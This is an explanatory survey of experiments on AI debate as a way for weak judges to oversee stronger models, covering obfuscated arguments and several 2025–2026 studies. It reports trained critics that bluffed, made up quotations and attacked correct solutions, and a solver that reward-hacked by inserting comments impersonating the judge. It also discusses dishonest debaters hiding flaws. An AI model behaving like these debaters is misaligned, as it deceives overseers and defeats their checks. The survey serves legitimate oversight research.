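| Reading of X | Is X true? | Does X imply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | yes | no |
| Stronger | no | yes |

The argument fails under both readings, but at a different step in each. The opponent therefore adopts the weaker reading when the honest debater attacks X and the stronger one when it attacks the implication. Saved copies of the opponent cannot change their reading in response to the attack. If they choose between the two readings at random, the honest debater can question several and show the judge a contradiction, since five copies would all agree only one time in sixteen. If they always give the same reading, the honest debater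 can predict it, because it is a copy of the same model, and attack the step that fails under that reading.

Cross-examination also works if the coder has hidden a known fault in module 12. The coder must either commit to a definite account of the module, which shows the reviewer what to attack, or let its copies contradict one another.

The coder's obfuscated argument about the program's cache also contains two statements, one of them false, but which one is false depends on the program, not on what the coder chooses to mean. A saved copy of the coder can explain precisely what "heavy load" means, but it can't reveal which statement is false, because the coder never knew.

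Another commenter on the 2020 post proposed a simpler way to force commitment. Both debaters would write out their full arguments beforehand, and each could quote short passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this was close to how she imagined running debates in practice, but that it works only when the argument is short enough to write down.

Saved copies could in principle also give the judge evidence about scrutability. The judge could secretly make some true steps in an argument false and ask copies of the debaters to find them. If they found 19 of 20 planted errors, the judge would have some reason to think they would have found a real one. But as with the test that uses secretly chosen primes, the planted errors would have to be as hard to find as the real one, and the judge knows less about the program than either debater.

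## What experiments with people and language models show

In 2020, people playing the dishonest debater deliberately built arguments with hidden errors. Most later experiments have used language models and had other aims. From 2022 to 2024, the usual test was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. A 2023 study led by Julian Michael found that debate helped judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Training models to debate these questions against themselves later raised judges' accuracy by about 4 per cent, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. But a judge who cannot see a story can gain a lot just from reading quotations from it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported more mixed results when weaker models judged debates on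 tasks where they could see everything the debaters saw.

### A first attempt to train an estimator

Guan and Hou ran the first full training of prover-estimator debate with language models. The training failed before it could test the theory, because the players never became good enough for a dishonest prover to hide anything from a competent estimator.

Each debate began with the claim that one option was the right answer to a multiple-choice question from QuALITY. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is very small by current standards. A larger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged at the leaves.

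Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator after every batch of debates to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a subclaim and the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). An estimator that always gives a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.25. They adjusted the prover after every fifth batch by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that received a high reward.

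Over as many as 100 rounds, the Brier score fluctuated without settling, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that the players converged on degenerate strategies, some of which exploit weaknesses in the estimator. However, they measured hardly any change in the prover from its starting model, so it can't have learned much of a strategy. They say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

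A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The first subclaim did not represent the claim above it, and the leaf had little to do with the first subclaim. The estimator's answers were close to 50 per cent at every level, although it was given the passage. Neither player can learn anything useful from the judge's ruling on a leaf that is unrelated to the original question.

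The game also differed from the one in the theorem. As Guan and Hou describe it, the prover did not say whether a figure was too high or too low, and the stakes did not rise from level to level. They trained the estimator only to be accurate, whereas the theorem's estimator plays a zero-sum game. The training also used a verdict on each subclaim along the path, though real supervisors would see only the leaf. The extra verdicts should have made the estimator's job easier, but it still did not improve.

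Guan and Hou worked from the 2025 preprint, and their paper appeared on 23 June 2026, shortly before the definition of stability was corrected. The correction makes little difference to their results, because they described stability only informally and did not measure it under either the original or the corrected definition. Instead, they took a majority vote among several checks of the same leaf and looked at whether the subclaims stayed on the subject. Repeated checks guard against a careless judge, but they do not make the conclusion hold when a subclaim is false.

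Guan and Hou attribute the failure to structure rather than scale, but they also list small models and shallow trees among its likely causes, and they did not test anything large enough to distinguish the two explanations. They planned comparisons with a model that answers directly and with ordinary recursive debate, but they report no final accuracy for either. They had no set of arguments with hidden flaws and no measure of obfuscation. They do not regard their results as refuting the protocol.

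### Critics that object to everything

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator that doubts a claim without reason loses points. Most experiments use simpler rules that reward the critic whenever the judge rejects the answer.

One project, published in July 2026, trained Qwen3-30B models on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. One debater proposed a solution and the other criticised it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether the solution was right, without seeing the answer key.

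The proposer solved more unseen questions correctly as training went on. It did better than a proposer trained to win the judge's approval without a critic, but worse than one rewarded directly from the answer key. But the judge's verdicts got worse. After about 50 training steps on the longer game, it began rejecting far more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language as incomplete or short of a full proof. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then denounce it in its last. The same thing happened more slowly with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

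The proposer could keep improving because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question. If the judge accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher average reward, even though the judge rejects most of them.

The researchers blamed the game's rules, under which the critic gains only by getting the solution rejected, gets no reward for honesty, and speaks last. They suggested heavily penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would make the protocol sound or just lead to subtler ways of fooling the judge.

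They also did not describe these critiques as unspecific objections, but the critiques closely resemble them. A critic can call any solution incomplete without naming a step for the judge to check, and these rules add no penalty if the charge is false. A critic that attacks a correct solution this way is like the engineer's bluffing opponent. The experiment provides much less evidence about the honest reviewer of the broken program.

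The evidence is also thin, since the main results come from one random seed and the researchers spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the questions before training. They suspect this is why the project limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words.

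Kenton and colleagues ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training, judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

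In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Under the limit, the critic mostly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing. It also objected to the wording of questions, for instance when a question did not specify whether the numbers had to be real, but this seldom won it a majority of votes. Instructions to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely by the end.

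When a critic objects that a proof skips a step, the judge at least has something to check. But every readable proof skips steps, so a critic can raise this objection as easily against a correct solution as against a wrong one. The engineer's written case for her payment system would also skip many steps.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied on bluffing, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. A judge could detect an invented quotation by checking the solution, but this one usually believed the critic. Requiring critics to be specific therefore does little good if the judge does not check what they say.

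In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues one side whatever the truth is. They can accept a critic that lies, provided that the solver's answers are right, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They were less happy with a critic that wrote in capitals and told the judge that the solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They also worry that limiting the critic's length may keep out some substantive criticism. A length limit hinders a critic with a subtle but real objection more than a critic with nothing to report.

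### Knowing that an answer is wrong and showing why

One of Kenton and colleagues' side experiments comes closer to the honest reviewer's position. They kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

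The same model could learn to recognise wrong answers much more easily than to convince a judge that they were wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Their result does not show whether the critic failed to find the mistake or found it but failed to convince the judge.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models could recognise that a solution was flawed and whether they could locate the error. Its five datasets contain long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several other subjects, including the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked or described the errors. Some models did much better at one task than at the other. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling flawed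 solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying the first error.

Human experts, whom Recchia and colleagues tested for comparison, showed a similar gap in some subjects.

| Material | Flawed items that the experts marked as flawed | Flawed items whose error they described as the reference did |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Explanations of whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
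| Sentences in surgical arguments | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 87% | 87% |

The last column probably exaggerates the gap, because a Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, and two lawyers may describe the same bad sentence differently and both be right. Still, the table suggests that how often an expert can say what is wrong depends on the subject, which is one reason to be careful about extending results from mathematics to other subjects.

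These are all errors that somebody found. For the science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write flawed solutions that would fool a non-expert with internet access but contain a clear first error that other experts would agree on. The closest thing in the datasets to an obfuscated argument may be a group of explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. For these explanations, the experts' descriptions matched the reference only 26 per cent of the time. Models and people often missed subtle mistakes when the conclusion was correct, perhaps because nothing prompted them to keep looking.

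### Whether debate helps a weak judge anyway

The solver did better with the Gemini critic than without it, whatever the critic learned to say. Without a critic, the solver learned reward hacking, or raising its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem. It began inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge checked less and less in them. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

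On unseen problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and 74.7 per cent with one. A solver trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap. After the peak, accuracy held steady with a critic and dropped without one, and Kenton and colleagues consider this more important. On tasks with no answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

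In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but it soon learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They argued that this happened because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This supports the original hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for problems the solver can solve.

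Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a cheaper way to study the same pressures in 2026. It does not train the debaters. It samples many possible turns and then favours the ones that do well with the judge, a method called best-of-n. If the researchers have N answers ranked by the judge from worst to best, and they draw n at random with replacement and keep the best one, the chance of keeping the answer ranked r is

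(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

Ten draws from 50 answers include the judge's favourite 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. Arcadia used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sample 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The solver could then favour solutions that survived the most damaging critiques. Each question cost about $500, so the main experiment had only 28 questions, taken from programming, formal proofs in Lean and ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

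When the solver faced the judge alone, stronger selection made its programs and proofs less accurate, even though the judge rated them higher. Adding a critic prevented this loss of accuracy. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

Selecting the critiques most effective against the solver made no measurable difference compared with only instructing the critic, which fits poorly with a method that relies on competition. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. Both findings could be right, because training lets a solver discover tricks that work on every question, including ways around a fixed critic, and best-of-n selection on single questions can't reproduce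 that. Arcadia also acknowledges that its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from stronger critics.

To save money, Arcadia gave the debaters no private reasoning, which put honest critics at a disadvantage. A critic would often announce a flaw, realise that it wasn't one, and do this several times before finding a real mistake. By then the judge had stopped trusting the critic. An honest reviewer who has to guess where an error is could lose credibility the same way.

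Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges without training or optimising the debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its own answer and nobody replies. In their debates, the critic was free to agree or disagree with the proposer. The original paper covered code and logic, and a later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's accuracy when debate replaced consultancy.

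| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 |
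| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues published these accuracy figures after Julian Michael criticised their main measure, macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right answers and on wrong ones. He pointed out that it can favour a judge that accepts and rejects about equally often, even if the judge is guessing. Five of the eight gains remain significant when measured by accuracy, which largely resolves his concern. But some of the gain comes from the weakness of consultancy. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well with only the proposed answer and no arguments as it did after a full debate. Hearing only the proposer's case made that judge worse, and adding the critic brought it roughly back to its original performance.

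Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an opponent, so the method is "a scaffolded grader" rather than debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game was not adversarial. It therefore can't show how well a judge would do against a critic trained to win, the setting in which the Qwen and Gemini experiments had problems.

In code and logic, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check. Among its correct verdicts on code, it had verified the solution itself in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Better judges also relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of that drop is probably because the questions critics get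 wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. A judge that does this will accept "there is an error somewhere" as readily from a critic that has learned to bluff as from a reliable one.

In this study, a judge who saw only the answer and one critique did as well as a judge who saw the whole debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a rebuttal didn't help their standard judge, but it clearly helped the weakened judge, which the critic had swayed more easily.

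### Tasks that leave little room for a hidden error

The obfuscated-arguments problem is broader than Elasky and colleagues describe. They say it does not directly apply to their protocol, because the theory assumes one argument, one rebuttal and particular gaps in computing power. But Barnes and Christiano encountered it in ordinary-language debates about physics, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse debates with many rounds of division.

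Their tasks largely avoid it, for a simpler reason. A critic can refute a program by finding an input that gives the wrong output, and the judge can confirm this without either of them knowing which line is at fault. Similarly, a proposed rule for an ARC puzzle fails if it contradicts one of the worked examples. The honest reviewer of the coder's broken program had no such test.

Of these recent experiments, only Guan and Hou's requires the debaters to divide a claim and continue on one part. In the others, the critic sees the whole solution and can attack any part of it, so it never has to choose between forty modules that look equally sound. Arcadia wants to study protocols with this kind of division next. The mathematics experiments also differ from the theory in that the judge rules on the final answer rather than the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who spots a flawed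 step may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is wrong, which is harder than checking one step.

We learn even less from these tasks about honest arguments that are hard to break into parts, because a solver that has found a correct solution to a competition problem can write it down as a derivation. Recchia and colleagues describe, but did not run, a task that would be harder for the honest debater. A debater reads part of a document and has to convince a judge of which word comes next. A language model may predict the word well from thousands of small patterns that it cannot put into words. If some less likely word is easier to defend, debate would reward the model for choosing that one. Experimenters could still score the answers, because they have the rest of the document.

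In a 2025 reply to Barnes, Irving said that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more experiments with people and datasets built to probe the problem. Barnes agreed, and wanted better-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted success to mean that the judge gets the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only ask whether debate beats some alternative need so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

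An experiment needs about 1,100 debates under each protocol to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. But a few careful debates can show that a protocol falls short of near-perfect reliability. A judge whose true accuracy is 80 per cent has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting twenty debates in a row correct. Averages can also hide obfuscated arguments that are possible on only a few questions. If they were possible on 5 per cent of questions, a sample of 28 would have a 24 per cent chance of including none of those questions.

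Experiments with people have a further weakness: a judge can score well without evaluating any arguments. Someone who knows the answer to 60 per cent of the questions, and trusts a model that is right on 90 per cent of the others, will be right 96 per cent of the time. A reanalysis of one earlier human study suggests that this strategy contributed to the study's positive result. The strategy fails when a model is wrong about something the judge doesn't know, which is the case debate is meant to handle.

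No dataset or human study published since 2025 appears to test obfuscated arguments directly. The closest is FindTheFlaws, which contains errors that experts could find. Guan and Hou recommend using deep argument trees with hidden flaws, but only after researchers get the players to learn the game at all.
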